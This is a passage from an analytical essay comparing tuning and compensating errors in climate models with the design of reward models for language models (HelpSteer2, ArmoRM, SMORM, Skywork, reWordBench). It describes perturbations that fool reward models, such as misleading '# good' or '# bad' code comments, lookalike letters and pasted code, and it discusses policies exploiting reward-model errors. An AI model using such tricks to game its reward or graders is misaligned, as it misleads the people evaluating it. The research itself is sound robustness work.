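The experiment is nearly circular because it constrains almost the same quantities the researchers varied. They present it as an upper limit on what process measurements could achieve, and expect the problem to be harder with more parameters or with structural errors.

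### Equally good models with different faults

When several versions of a model do about equally well, comparing them can show which errors tuning can affect. *Exploration of diverse solutions for the calibration of imperfect climate models* (Peatier, Sanderson and Terray, 2024) describes a search for such versions of the atmospheric component of CNRM-CM6-1. The researchers ran it with 102 combinations of 30 parameters, fitted an emulator to the results and used it to predict the results of 100,000 more combinations. From those predicted to beat the developers' version, they chose 12 that differed from one another as much as possible and ran the real model with them.

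For surface temperature alone, 11 of the 12 runs finished, and all 11 beat the developers' version, with mean squared errors of 1.62 to 1.99 compared with 2.01. But the runs were too warm or too cold in different places, including Antarctica, India and southern Europe.

Peatier and colleagues then repeated the search with a combined score for temperature, rainfall, surface pressure and two kinds of radiation. This time, none of the ten runs that finished beat the developers' version, although the emulator had predicted that all of them would, which shows why promising values need testing in the real model. Nine were close enough to count as comparable, given how much other climate models differ. Every new version improved on temperature but did worse on rainfall and pressure. The version with the smallest rainfall error simulated radiation over tropical oceans poorly, and another that simulated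 it better had a larger rainfall error.

Most of these trade-offs are a milder problem than cancellation within a single total, because they are visible in the separate variables. They also help to identify structural error. Peatier and colleagues found the main geographical patterns in which the 102 runs differed, then measured how much of each run's error those patterns could describe. With 18 patterns, about 37% of the average temperature error could not be described. With all 102 patterns the figure was 26%, so the exact share depends on the method. This part of the error was similar in every version, and tuning these 30 parameters could not be expected to remove it.

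The results also somewhat support tuning by hand, since the developers' version had the best combined score. However, the search was based on only 102 runs and did not account for uncertainty in the observations.

### Can data confirm a model that was tuned to them?

Many scientists and philosophers hold that if a team tunes a model to some data, the model's match with those data does not count in its favour. This position is known as the no-double-counting rule. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change took this view in its fifth assessment report, which says that modellers cannot use tuned quantities for evaluation and that closely related ones provide "only weak tests of model performance".

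Steele and Werndl (2016), in *The Diversity of Model Tuning Practices in Climate Science*, argue that the rule is too strict. They accept the philosopher Frisch's worry that modellers may choose a parameterization just to improve the fit and so compensate for structural errors elsewhere. In such cases the better fit has to be weighed against the model's lower plausibility. But they think much ordinary tuning isn't like this.

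Their main example is a 2007 study in which Stone and colleagues explained global temperatures from 1940 to 2005 as a sum of responses to greenhouse gases, sulphate pollution, volcanoes and the Sun.

$$T_{\text{obs}} = \beta_1 T_1 + \beta_2 T_2 + \beta_3 T_3 + \beta_4 T_4 + \varepsilon$$

Stone and colleagues took the pattern $T_i$ for each influence from climate models and estimated its strength $\beta_i$ from the temperature record. Including or omitting each influence gives 16 possible models. The estimates for greenhouse gases, sulphates and volcanoes were clearly different from zero, so they favoured the model with those three. They used the same temperatures to estimate the strengths and to choose between the models. Steele and Werndl point out that this is standard hypothesis testing, which few scientists would call illegitimate.

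Steele and Werndl acknowledge that the test assumes the fullest of the 16 models is true, so the data can't confirm or refute that model. If all 16 share a structural error, the estimated strengths can compensate for it, and the test may not reveal it.

Cross-validation, which they also discuss, doesn't need that assumption. A modeller fits the model to all but one of the data points, predicts the missing one, and repeats this for every point, so all the data are used for both fitting and testing. It does assume that the points come independently from the same source. In the example with length and formatting, the weights $(1, 2, -2)$ would fit any two of the benchmark pairs and correctly predict the third. They fail only on a new kind of pair. Cross-validation is therefore good at detecting a model that has memorised noise, but can miss errors that cancel throughout the data.

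The Max Planck Institute's model is a useful test of the dispute because Mauritsen and Roeckner say openly that they tuned it to past warming. Their working target was a climate sensitivity of about 3 °C. They chose it from the team's general experience in 2014, without calculating what sensitivity the temperature record implied, and at one point discussed rejecting anything above 4 °C. To check their progress they ran the atmosphere overnight with the sea surface 4 °C warmer and measured the feedback parameter $\lambda$ (the one in the earlier formula for warming). They then estimated the new sensitivity from that of the old model:

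$$\text{sensitivity} \approx \text{sensitivity}_{\text{old}} \times \frac{\lambda_{\text{old}}}{\lambda}$$

The new feedback was half as strong as the old one, so the sensitivity had doubled, which is how they discovered the 7 °C version.

Under the no-double-counting rule, the final model's excellent match with past warming is not evidence for the model. This seems right for the total warming, because the team was looking for a version that matched and would have kept looking if this one hadn't. But some of the team's choices had independent support. The most effective change, stronger mixing in shallow clouds, drew on new research into how such mixing affects cloud feedback, and it didn't harm other parts of the simulation. That makes it less ad hoc than a change supported only by the better fit.

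The temperature record also remained useful after the tuning, because the team had tuned the model to match the total warming and the timing of that warming was still a partly independent check. The timing counted against the alternative that strong aerosol cooling was offsetting high sensitivity. Steele and Werndl's more permissive view fits this case better than a complete ban on using the same data to tune and test a model.

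Mauritsen and Roeckner call a reasonable match with the record of past warming a necessary but insufficient test of a model's projections, and say that modelling centres must document how much that record influenced their decisions. Without that documentation, an outsider can't tell which results the model was tuned to match and which it predicted.

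## Are multi-objective reward models tuned in a comparable way?

Climate modellers choose values for a few dozen parameters so that a model matches selected observations. Training automatically sets almost all the parameters in a reward model, but developers still decide which attributes people should rate, how to combine the scores and how to correct known biases. Two models from June 2024 make these choices unusually easy to see, although leading developers have since moved to other designs.

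### Weights chosen on a benchmark

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, describe a dataset that the chip company NVIDIA built for training reward models. About 1,000 people rated two answers to each of 10,681 prompts. At least three of them scored every answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The researchers then added a layer with five outputs to a language model and trained it to predict the ratings. This is attribute regression. If $f_\theta(x,y)$ stands for the model's internal features, $W$ for the added layer and $a$ for the ratings, training minimises the average of

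$$\left\| W^\top f_\theta(x,y) - a \right\|^2$$

Regression has advantages over preference pairs. A score of 3 should mean the same on every prompt, whereas Bradley–Terry scores are comparable only within a prompt. The researchers also argue that a model that predicts verbosity separately is less likely to mistake length for quality.

To rank answers, though, someone has to turn the five scores into one. For the version with 70 billion parameters, the team used

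$$0.65 \times \text{helpfulness} + 0.8 \times \text{correctness} + 0.45 \times \text{coherence} + 0.55 \times \text{complexity} - 0.4 \times \text{verbosity}$$

In an appendix, the developers attribute these weights to "a search for optimal weights" without naming the data. In the section on training language models, they explain that they kept the first three weights and dropped the other two because this combination gave the "best differentiation between chosen and rejected responses in RewardBench prompts". So they chose at least those three weights by performance on RewardBench, where they also report an accuracy of 88.8%.

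Only the four ratios between the weights affect the ranking, but they are enough to compensate for errors in the attribute scores. If the correctness score rises with length, for example, a negative weight on verbosity will offset some of that effect. This is not overfitting in the usual sense, because four ratios are far too few to fit 2,985 comparisons individually. The team also chose RewardBench partly because its 23 sub-categories make overfitting less likely.

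The weights on complexity and verbosity have opposite signs, like the length and formatting weights in the earlier worked example. An answer that scores one point higher on both gains only 0.15, but one that scores one point higher on complexity alone gains 0.55. Neither weight is necessarily an error, since people may well prefer sophisticated answers that don't ramble. The team dropped both terms before training its policies, so the policies could not exploit them, but they also learned from a different total than the one that scored 88.8%.

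### A length correction balanced on one dataset

ArmoRM, the open model with 19 attributes, gets its weights differently. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) started with an 8-billion-parameter reward model that most of them had helped train on preference pairs. They froze it and fitted 19 linear outputs to ratings from eight datasets. Some attributes are near-duplicates, such as correctness in the original HelpSteer and truthfulness in UltraFeedback. The researchers kept these separate because people had rated HelpSteer, while GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, had rated UltraFeedback.

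They then trained the gating network, which sets the 19 weights, on ten sets of preference pairs. No search on a benchmark was needed. The weights can't be negative, however, and most attribute scores rose with verbosity, so any combination of them would have favoured long answers. The researchers therefore corrected each score $r_k$ before combining them:

$$r_k' = r_k - \lambda_k\, r_{\text{verbosity}}$$

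They chose each $\lambda_k$ so that the corrected score had zero Spearman rank correlation with the verbosity score on UltraFeedback. Both the attribute scores and the gating network were also trained partly on UltraFeedback, so it didn't provide an independent test of the correction.

Suppose that on UltraFeedback each extra point of verbosity is associated with 0.4 extra points of helpfulness. If we use ordinary correlation for simplicity, the correction sets $\lambda = 0.4$ and removes the trend. On prompts where an extra point of verbosity is associated with only 0.1 points of helpfulness, the corrected score would penalise verbosity by 0.3 per point, and on prompts where the figure is 0.7, it would still favour verbosity by 0.3 per point. Like adjusting the fall speed of ice crystals until the energy budget balances, the correction cancels a bias on the reference data without removing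 its source.

The length correction can also remove real differences in quality, since longer answers are sometimes more helpful. Because $r_{\text{verbosity}}$ is itself a prediction, its errors enter every other attribute. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the model it started from, but Wang, Xiong and colleagues did not report a version without the length correction, so it is unclear how much the correction contributed.

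### What developers do now

NVIDIA has since switched to a generative reward model. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes training Qwen3-235B, an open-weight language model, to discuss the strengths and weaknesses of two answers, give each a helpfulness score and then rank them. This model has no attribute weights to tune. The developers tracked its performance on RM-Bench, JudgeBench and an internal test set during training, though that alone doesn't mean they tuned it to those tests.

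Other developers replace the weights with written principles. *RewardAnything* (2025) presents a reward model that takes a principle in ordinary language along with the answers, so a user can change the criteria without retraining. The model in *RLBFF* (2025) answers yes or no to whether a response satisfies a stated principle, and the score is the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no". When its developers test it on a benchmark, they give it the principle that best describes each sub-category. They therefore make a choice much like the one in HelpSteer2, but in words and separately for each sub-category.

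The choice of principles can matter a lot. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), principles that language models wrote for themselves barely improved their judgements on parts of RewardBench and PPE, while a filtered set improved those judgements significantly.

Some more specialised systems still score attributes separately. *IntelliAsk* (2026) scores research questions with a frozen language model and one small trained network per objective. *Pragma-VL* (2026) balances safety and helpfulness in a model that also processes images, and compares reward model designs by the policies they train. Training with a single-output reward model made the policy far worse than before. A reward model that learned the attributes first and then how to combine them helped only marginally, and the preferred design learned both in parallel. Earlier evidence that attribute ratings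 and plain preference pairs give similar benchmark scores may therefore not carry over to policy training, although *Pragma-VL* tested only one base model.

Many developers now combine several rewards while they train the policy. Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization*, describe this for LongCat-Flash, a language model from the Chinese company Meituan. Mathematics and code answers receive scores for correctness and length, instruction-following answers for compliance and a rubric, and general writing for length, a rubric and a preference model's opinion. Adding the raw scores would give the most influence to whichever varies most. Putting them on a common scale fixes that, but two correlated scores still count the same quality twice, and negatively correlated scores can cancel useful differences.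 (These need not be errors. Two accurate scores can cancel too.)

Their remedy, whitening, multiplies the vector of scores by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the scores, and then adds up the results. For two scores $A_1$ and $A_2$ with unit variance and correlation $\rho$, this works out as

$$\frac{A_1 + A_2}{\sqrt{1+\rho}}$$

When two scores have equal variances, the sum of the whitened scores is the plain sum divided by a constant, so the ranking of answers stays the same and errors that cancelled before still cancel. Three of the four tasks have only two scores. Whitening can still rebalance the tasks against each other, and it has more effect when there are three scores or unequal variances. Bai and colleagues report better instruction following and writing from the whole method, which also changes how they scale each score.

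### Training on pairs and ratings together

Attribute ratings are expensive and preference pairs are plentiful, so Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, train one model on both. Their model, SMORM, has one output for overall preference, with weights $w_S$, and a set of outputs for attributes, with weights $W_M$. Both use the same internal features. Training minimises the sum of the two losses, averaged over preference pairs and over rated answers respectively:

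$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{pairs}}\left[\log\left(1 + e^{-w_S^\top (f_\theta(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - f_\theta(x,y_{\text{rejected}}))}\right)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{ratings}}\left\| W_M^\top f_\theta(x,y) - a \right\|^2$$

With a Mistral-7B base model, 40,000 preference pairs and the HelpSteer2 ratings, the accuracy of the average attribute score rose from 66.0% to 79.9% on RewardBench and from 52.0% to 64.4% on RM-Bench.

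Zhang and colleagues also prove that a high overall score $r_S$ guarantees a minimum for the average of the $K$ attribute scores:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k(x,y) \;\ge\; c\, r_S(x,y) - \varepsilon$$

The theorem can't rule out compensating errors. It assumes that the covariances between the attribute ratings and the overall score add up to zero or more, which is plausible because people usually prefer answers with better ratings, but this restricts only the sum. If the overall score had a covariance of +2 with verbosity, −1 with correctness and 0 with everything else, the assumption would still hold, and long, wrong answers could meet the minimum. The theorem also concerns the model's own attribute scores, not the true qualities, and its guarantee is weak if $\varepsilon$ is large.

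#### New prompts

Zhang and colleagues tested the model on unfamiliar prompts by training reward models on one collection of preference pairs, then using reinforcement learning to train a small policy on prompts from another. They also tried best-of-n selection with up to 405 answers. A larger reward model trained on the second collection scored the results. With Gemma-2B as the base model, these scores kept rising under SMORM in both tests. GRM, a competing method that adds a text-generation task to reward training, did well in reinforcement learning but got worse in best-of-n selection. ODIN, which separates quality from length, showed the opposite pattern.

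With the stronger Mistral-7B as the base model, SMORM clearly outperformed GRM, but there were no clear signs that the policy was exploiting either GRM or a plain reward model. The problem SMORM is meant to solve may therefore be mostly a weakness of small models, at least in this test. The judge was also another reward model, so it may share some errors with the models being tested.

A policy trained against the plain reward model improved on only two of the five attributes, complexity and verbosity, and got worse on the other three, whereas one trained against SMORM improved on all five. However, the attribute scores came from SMORM itself, so the comparison favours SMORM.

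#### Style inside the attribute scores

The most relevant result is a case study on RM-Bench. The right answer's lead over the wrong one in correctness score should be the same whether its style is showier (easy), the same (normal) or plainer (hard). The table shows the right answer's average lead on each attribute, in normalised units, for a model trained only on HelpSteer2 ratings and for SMORM. The last row is the unweighted average of the five rows above it.

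| Attribute | Ratings only: easy | Normal | Hard | SMORM: easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.11 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Correctness | −0.32 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Coherence | 0.41 | 0.07 | −0.28 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Complexity | 0.90 | 0.17 | −0.56 | 0.26 | −0.02 | −0.30 |
| Verbosity | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.05 | −0.30 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
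| Average | 0.19 | 0.06 | −0.04 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.20 |

In the model trained only on ratings, the correctness score falls as an answer becomes showier and the coherence score rises. Their sum puts the right answer ahead by 0.09, 0.07 and 0.04, a lead that hardly depends on style, although both scores do. But nothing offsets the complexity score, so the overall average still favours showy answers.

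SMORM largely fixes the correctness score, but its complexity and verbosity scores now move in opposite directions and almost cancel, with sums of −0.04, −0.01 and 0.03. On easy pairs, the verbosity score is lower for the right answer even though that answer is longer. Either the score is wrong or its sign is reversed so that brevity counts as a merit. Correcting it by flipping its sign would make the average much more sensitive to style, changing the average lead from 0.26 to 0.38 on easy pairs and from 0.20 to 0.07 on hard ones.

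This is close to a measured case of compensating errors in a reward model, but it has important gaps. The figures are averages over many pairs, so they don't show that the two scores cancel within each pair. A reversed sign would make the offset deliberate. Zhang and colleagues were trying to explain why attribute models do badly on easy and normal pairs, not looking for cancellation. They suggested that such models penalise long answers, but their figures don't support this well. On the easy pairs that the ratings-only model got wrong, complexity favoured the right answer by 0.40, while helpfulness and correctness favoured the wrong one by 0.76 and 0.87.

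### Labels that rise and fall together

The positive correlation that SMORM's theorem requires also makes attributes hard to separate. In HelpSteer2, ratings of correctness and helpfulness have a correlation of 0.943. This is partly by design, because the annotator instructions describe helpfulness as an overall quality rating. Wang, Dong and colleagues add that almost all the answers were coherent, so differences in helpfulness came mainly from factual accuracy.

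If two ratings have the same variance and a correlation of $\rho$, differences between them account for only a fraction $(1-\rho)/2$ of their variation, which is 2.9% here. In a regression that predicts preferences from these two attributes alone, each weight's standard error would be $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ times, or about 3 times, as large as with uncorrelated attributes. A developer would need about nine times as much data to estimate the weights equally well.

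With the weights of 0.65 on helpfulness and 0.8 on correctness, an answer that is one point better on both gains 1.45. It would gain the same if helpfulness had a weight of 1.45 and correctness had none. The two weightings give different results for an answer that is one point more helpful but one point less correct, which loses 0.15 under the original weights and gains 1.45 under the alternative. Such answers are rare in the data, so a benchmark with a similar mix could barely distinguish a reward model that gives weight to correctness from one that gives it none.

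NVIDIA's weights may show this. The printed list of weights for its 340-billion-parameter model has one entry too many, but the weights are probably 0.3 for helpfulness and 0.74 for correctness. Helpfulness would then count for 41% as much as correctness in the larger model and 81% in the smaller one, although both models were trained on the same ratings.

Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, measured how often two objectives conflict. They took pairs from the original HelpSteer, left out ties, and counted how often the answer rated more helpful was rated lower on another attribute. This happened in 2.7% of pairs for correctness, 6.7% for coherence and 20.2% for complexity. Helpfulness conflicted with brevity in 77.4% of pairs.

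They also had a language model answer new prompts and scored its answers with ArmoRM. The correlation between the correctness and helpfulness scores was 0.981, compared with 0.853 for the human ratings in HelpSteer. ArmoRM may therefore separate the two attributes even less than people do, although the two correlations come from different sets of answers and noise in the human ratings lowers their correlation.

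Tsoi and Dönmez tested whether such measurements predict when a policy can improve on two objectives at once. The predictions mostly held for HelpSteer, where policies improved on helpfulness and correctness together at every setting but had to trade helpfulness against brevity. They failed for UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4. Helpfulness correlated with honesty, truthfulness and instruction following at 0.81 to 0.88, yet every policy got worse on the second objective.

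The policies had started to write very long, repetitive answers. When the researchers limited repetition, answers became less than half as long and both scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15, while the HelpSteer scores barely changed. The researchers can't tell whether the answers really improved or ArmoRM just gives repetitive answers lower scores. They trained each policy only once, on language models with 7 billion parameters, and ArmoRM's training data had included both datasets. Still, the result shows that two scores may stop correlating when a policy changes the kind of answers it writes.

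### How far the comparison holds

Developers of physical models and of reward models both adjust uncertain numbers to match aggregate results, but they do so under very different conditions.

| | Climate and turbulence models | Reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustable numbers | Five in the k–ε model, a few dozen in a typical climate study | Billions in the network, sometimes plus a few weights that developers set |
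| Targets | Energy balance, temperature, friction and other measurements | Preference labels, ratings and sometimes benchmark scores |
| Structural error | Large, because simple formulas replace processes too small to calculate | Probably smaller, but a single score can't represent every pattern of preference |
| Reference data for the parts | Detailed simulations and some observations | Human ratings, with exact checks for a few attributes |
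| Physical constraints | Conservation of energy, mass and momentum | None |

The closest match is the choice of weights in HelpSteer2, where developers set a handful of numbers to improve an overall score. ArmoRM's length correction is also similar, because it offsets a bias on one reference dataset. Most of the fitting in a reward model differs from this kind of tuning.

A climate modeller usually knows a plausible range for each parameter, and so can recognise an unrealistic value such as the droplet radius in CM3w. Nobody knows what value any of the 8 billion parameters in a reward model should have, so nobody can recognise a compensating value this way. Having so many parameters is also an advantage, because a large network can probably learn a correctness score that ignores length if fitting its training data requires it, whereas no choice of coefficients makes an eddy-viscosity formula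 exact.

Reward models still have some structural limits. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, giving each answer a single score can't reproduce all three preferences. A linear layer on frozen features, as in ArmoRM, can't recover information missing from those features. But hidden errors seem more likely to come from training data that never separate the attributes than from the form of the model. Developers can collect answers that are helpful in tone but wrong, so the outlook is better than in turbulence modelling, where more data would not correct a faulty closure formula.

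Conservation of energy also requires climate models to have a balanced energy budget, which puts constant pressure on modellers to introduce compensating errors. A reward model's scores for helpfulness and correctness have no required total, so the model can be biased in one direction and just lose a few points on a benchmark. Compensating errors should therefore arise less readily in reward models, unless developers select models or weights by their overall scores. The lack of a conservation law also removes a useful check, since a climate modeller who finds that energy isn't conserved knows at once that something is wrong.

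An attribute model's total is a weighted sum, so anyone can calculate exactly how much each attribute contributed. But an error budget like the one for skin friction also needs a reference value for every part, and no simulation can supply the right value for helpfulness. Even after NVIDIA and its contractor had discarded about half of all annotations, agreement between annotators was 0.79 for helpfulness and correctness but only 0.43 for coherence and complexity, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Better measurement would not remove all of this disagreement, because some of it reflects different tastes. An error budget could at least cover length, many mathematical answers and code that developers can run, since these have exact references.

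The biggest difference is that the atmosphere doesn't respond to mistakes in a climate model, whereas a policy learns to produce whatever the reward model overrates. Errors that cancel on 99% of ordinary answers could still do serious harm, because training can make the other 1% common. The balance between scores also changes during training, so Bai and colleagues keep re-estimating the correlations between their rewards. Compensating errors may therefore do more damage in a reward model than climate modellers' experience suggests, even if they occur less often. But developers can read a policy's answers soon after training begins, while nobody can check a climate projection for 2100 until much later.

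## Do good scores on many benchmarks show that a reward model is accurate?

If a reward model does well on one benchmark only because its errors happen to cancel there, it should do worse on a benchmark where the same errors combine differently. Anyone can check this by comparing published scores. But the scores may also differ because developers fitted the model too closely to one benchmark, because the model relies on a shortcut that works only there, or because the two benchmarks reward different things.

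### Higher on RewardBench, but not elsewhere

Liu and colleagues compared 31 open reward models in the paper that introduced Skywork-Reward-V2. Models with higher RewardBench scores tended to do better on newer benchmarks too, but as RewardBench scores rose from about 80% to over 90%, the average on the newer benchmarks sometimes rose, sometimes fell and sometimes barely changed.

The paper lists full scores for 24 earlier scalar models, which give the correlations below. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise together in a perfect straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.)

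| Newer benchmark | Correlation with RewardBench |
|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.87 |
| PPE correctness | 0.49 |
| JudgeBench | 0.42 |
| RM-Bench | 0.39 |
| RMB | 0.05 |
| PPE preference | −0.03 |

QRM-Gemma-2-27B scores 94.4% on RewardBench, almost the same as the 94.3% of Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, which has the same base model. But it scores only 53.4% on RMB, where the Skywork model scores 69.4%, and its 52.3% on PPE preference is barely better than guessing. Leaving out this outlier raises the two lowest correlations, but only to about 0.2.

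Memorised test questions can't explain most of this. According to Malik and colleagues, about 70% of the prompts in RewardBench 2 are previously unseen questions from real users, and scores on it still follow RewardBench closely. A better explanation is that the benchmarks measure different things. RMB and PPE preference both measure agreement with someone's preferences, and their scores correlate at 0.80. RewardBench mostly tests whether a model can spot a definite fault.

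An experiment by Liu and colleagues supports this explanation. They trained a reward model in the same way on each of several dozen public datasets. The model trained on 100,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, the site that also supplied the PPE preference pairs, had the best score on PPE preference, 69.4%. But it scored only 74.5% on RewardBench and 58.4% on RM-Bench, while one trained on UltraFeedback scored 85.0% and 71.8%. Voters tend to favour long, heavily formatted answers, so the model probably learned a bias that is also present in the PPE preference labels. This shared error would raise its score on PPE preference and lower it on RM-Bench.

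Also, 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or very similar training data. The 20 scores therefore amount to far fewer than 20 independent results, and if the shared data contain a bias, comparing the models won't reveal it. Changing the training method didn't help much. Among the models built on Gemma-2-27B, every variant with a modified loss had a lower average score than Skywork's original.

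These results look like hidden overfitting, because developers kept raising a score after it had stopped predicting much else. They provide little evidence about cancellation, because none of these benchmarks measures a model's errors separately.

### Better data raised every score

Skywork's models are the best evidence that high scores aren't mostly luck. The table compares the 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 with its 2025 successor. Both started from the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but the first was trained on fewer than 80,000 preference pairs and the second on 26 million.

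| Benchmark | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 (2024) | Skywork-Reward-V2 8B (2025) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 93.1 | 96.4 | 3.3 |
| RewardBench 2 | 71.8 | 84.1 | 12.3 |
| PPE preference | 62.2 | 77.3 | 15.1 |
| PPE correctness | 62.5 | 83.4 | 20.9 |
| RMB | 66.6 | 86.4 | 19.8 |
| RM-Bench | 64.7 | 92.8 | 28.1 |
| JudgeBench | 62.9 | 80.0 | 17.1 |

RewardBench barely registered an improvement that was obvious everywhere else.

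Checking the labels helped more than adding pairs. When Liu and colleagues added 12 million unchecked pairs to their starting data, the scores hardly changed. Annotators verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, using search engines for factual claims and having code run where they could. After each of eight rounds, the team looked for verified pairs that the current reward model got wrong and collected more like them. Language models labelled these new pairs, using similar human-checked examples as a guide. In a second stage, the team used a reward model trained only on human-checked pairs to help filter the rest of the data. The team also recovered some rejected pairs by swapping their labels.

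Over the eight rounds, the average benchmark score rose from 73.0 to 83.0 with checked and corrected labels. It rose only from 70.0 to 72.2 with the original labels, and from 71.0 to 74.2 when language models did the checking without human guidance.

The simpler explanation for the gains is that the errors shrank, since it is hard to see why correcting labels would make them cancel more neatly on seven differently constructed tests. The search for similar mistakes also added training pairs of the kinds the model had been getting wrong, an approach that follows from the algebra of margin errors. The gain on RM-Bench is particularly informative because the wrong answer in its hard comparisons has the showier style. Accuracy on those comparisons rose from 49.3% to 86.5%, so the newer model relies much less on style.

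The developers also removed any training example that shared a run of 13 words or word fragments with a benchmark prompt, to prevent contamination (test material in the training data). They couldn't have adjusted their early experiments to RewardBench 2, because it didn't exist yet. On a private set of pairs, the 8-billion-parameter model agreed with people 81.2% of the time, compared with 74.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

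The weak correlations in the earlier table depend on which models are compared. Across the eight Skywork-Reward-V2 models, RewardBench has a correlation of 0.90 with PPE preference and 0.95 with RMB. These models differ mainly in size and base model, and the more capable ones score higher on all the benchmarks. RewardBench is much less informative for comparing models trained on different data.

These results don't rule out that the remaining errors cancel each other out, because Liu and colleagues did not measure the bias for each attribute separately. They also compared versions of their method by average benchmark score, so most of the benchmarks were not fully independent tests. In early trials that they describe as under-studied, reward models trained on a mix of pairs with opposite preferences picked up spurious cues such as plain text formatting. A large dataset that contains such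 conflicts could teach new shortcuts.

### The same answers in different words

A new benchmark changes both the questions and what counts as a good answer. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps the RewardBench pairs and alters their text in 28 ways that should not affect which answer is better. Nine of the changes use fixed templates, such as extra quotation marks or an irrelevant sentence. Ten imitate everyday noise, including typos, paraphrases and speech recognition errors. The other nine target code, mathematics or safety.

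They tested ten leading models from December 2024, seven scalar and three generative. The table gives accuracy before and after six of the changes.

| Change | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 (scalar) | InternLM2-20B (scalar) | Skywork-Critic-70B (generative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaces around punctuation | 92 → 91 | 89 → 89 | 93 → 92 |
| Paraphrase by a language model | 91 → 75 | 88 → 80 | 92 → 82 |
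| Letters replaced by lookalikes, such as Cyrillic "е" | 90 → 59 | 88 → 53 | 92 → 59 |
| Answer formats swapped in mathematics | 95 → 73 | 94 → 95 | 97 → 83 |
| Right code marked "# bad", wrong code marked "# good" | 93 → 22 | 96 → 56 | 99 → 42 |
| Wrong code pasted after the right code, and vice versa | 93 → 15 | 96 → 39 | 99 → 49 |

The mathematics result clearly shows a shortcut. In RewardBench, every right answer to a mathematics problem gives its result in a LaTeX box, and every wrong one puts it under the heading "# Answer". When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, the Skywork model's score fell by 22 points. A model that relied only on the format would have fallen to about 0%, so the Skywork model must have used other information too. InternLM2-20B wasn't affected.

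The results for code are the most dramatic, with several far below chance. Comments don't affect what a program does, and the pasted code never runs because the original program has already returned its result. These failures are serious, and RewardBench had never tested for them, but they don't explain the models' good scores on it because its original pairs contain no such comments or pasted code.

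Paraphrasing comes closest to a test for overfitting. A model that scores answers by their meaning should do just as well on paraphrased answers, but these three models scored 8 to 16 points lower. The paraphrases themselves may have caused some of that drop, because rewriting an answer can remove the small flaw that made it worse or introduce a new one. Wu and colleagues checked the paraphrases only on a small scale.

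QRM-Llama3.1-8B ranked 70% of the Python pairs correctly, and 91% after Wu and colleagues added "# bad" to every line of both programs. These comments don't change what the programs do, so they may have improved accuracy by cancelling an existing error in the model. But the model's accuracy on the unaltered RewardBench pairs was only 71% in their study, compared with 93.1% in Liu and colleagues' table. The two studies average the categories differently, but that may not explain such a large gap, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

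To make reward models more robust, Wu and colleagues trained one to give an answer $y$ and its paraphrase $\tilde{y}$ similar scores. If $s$ is the human rating, training minimises the average of

$$\left(r(x,y) - s\right)^2 + \alpha \left(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde{y})\right)^2$$

The first term is ordinary regression, and the second penalises any difference between the two scores. With $\alpha = 10$, a difference of 0.5 points adds 2.5 to the loss, as much as missing the rating by about 1.6 points. The team trained on the HelpSteer2 ratings and combined the five attribute scores using the weights NVIDIA had chosen for its 70-billion-parameter model.

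| RewardBench category | Original text: standard model | Original text: paraphrase-trained | Altered text: standard model | Altered text: paraphrase-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 90.5 | 78.3 | 82.6 |
| Hard chat | 70.6 | 66.4 | 54.1 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 78.9 | 75.3 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 84.9 | 65.9 | 69.1 |

The new model did better on altered text in three of the four categories, even though paraphrases were the only alterations used in its training and most of the test alterations were of other kinds. When each model chose from 64 candidate answers, a language-model judge preferred the new model's choice to the standard model's in up to 59% of comparisons. But the new model did worse on the original text in every category, so a team that looked only at RewardBench would have rejected it. Climate modellers had the same problem when they repaired the ice clouds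 in CESM2.

Cancelling errors could produce this pattern, because removing one error would expose the other. Losing a shortcut would also produce it, and seems more likely here. The standard model had probably scored some of its points by relying on particular wordings, and training on paraphrases made those cues less useful.

### A neutral average made of opposite biases

*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* directly measures a case of cancellation using StereoSet, a dataset in which each item has a short context and several possible next sentences. After "My professor is a Hispanic man", for example, the stereotypical continuation says that he came to the country illegally, and the anti-stereotypical one says that he is a legal citizen. The paper tests five well-known reward models on 2,123 such pairs. The table shows how often each model preferred the anti-stereotypical sentence,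 converted from the log-odds in the paper. A model with no preference would score 50%.

| Reward model | All pairs | Gender | Profession | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 49% | 36% | 42% | 57% | 60% |
| INF-ORM-70B | 47% | 37% | 39% | 56% | 56% |
| ArmoRM | 46% | 33% | 39% | 54% | 54% |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 45% | 36% | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| InternLM2-7B | 59% | 48% | 52% | 67% | 67% |

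The Skywork model seems almost perfectly neutral overall. In fact it favours stereotypes about gender and profession and avoids those about race and religion, and the two tendencies nearly cancel. (The figures for religion are uncertain, since they come from only 78 pairs.)

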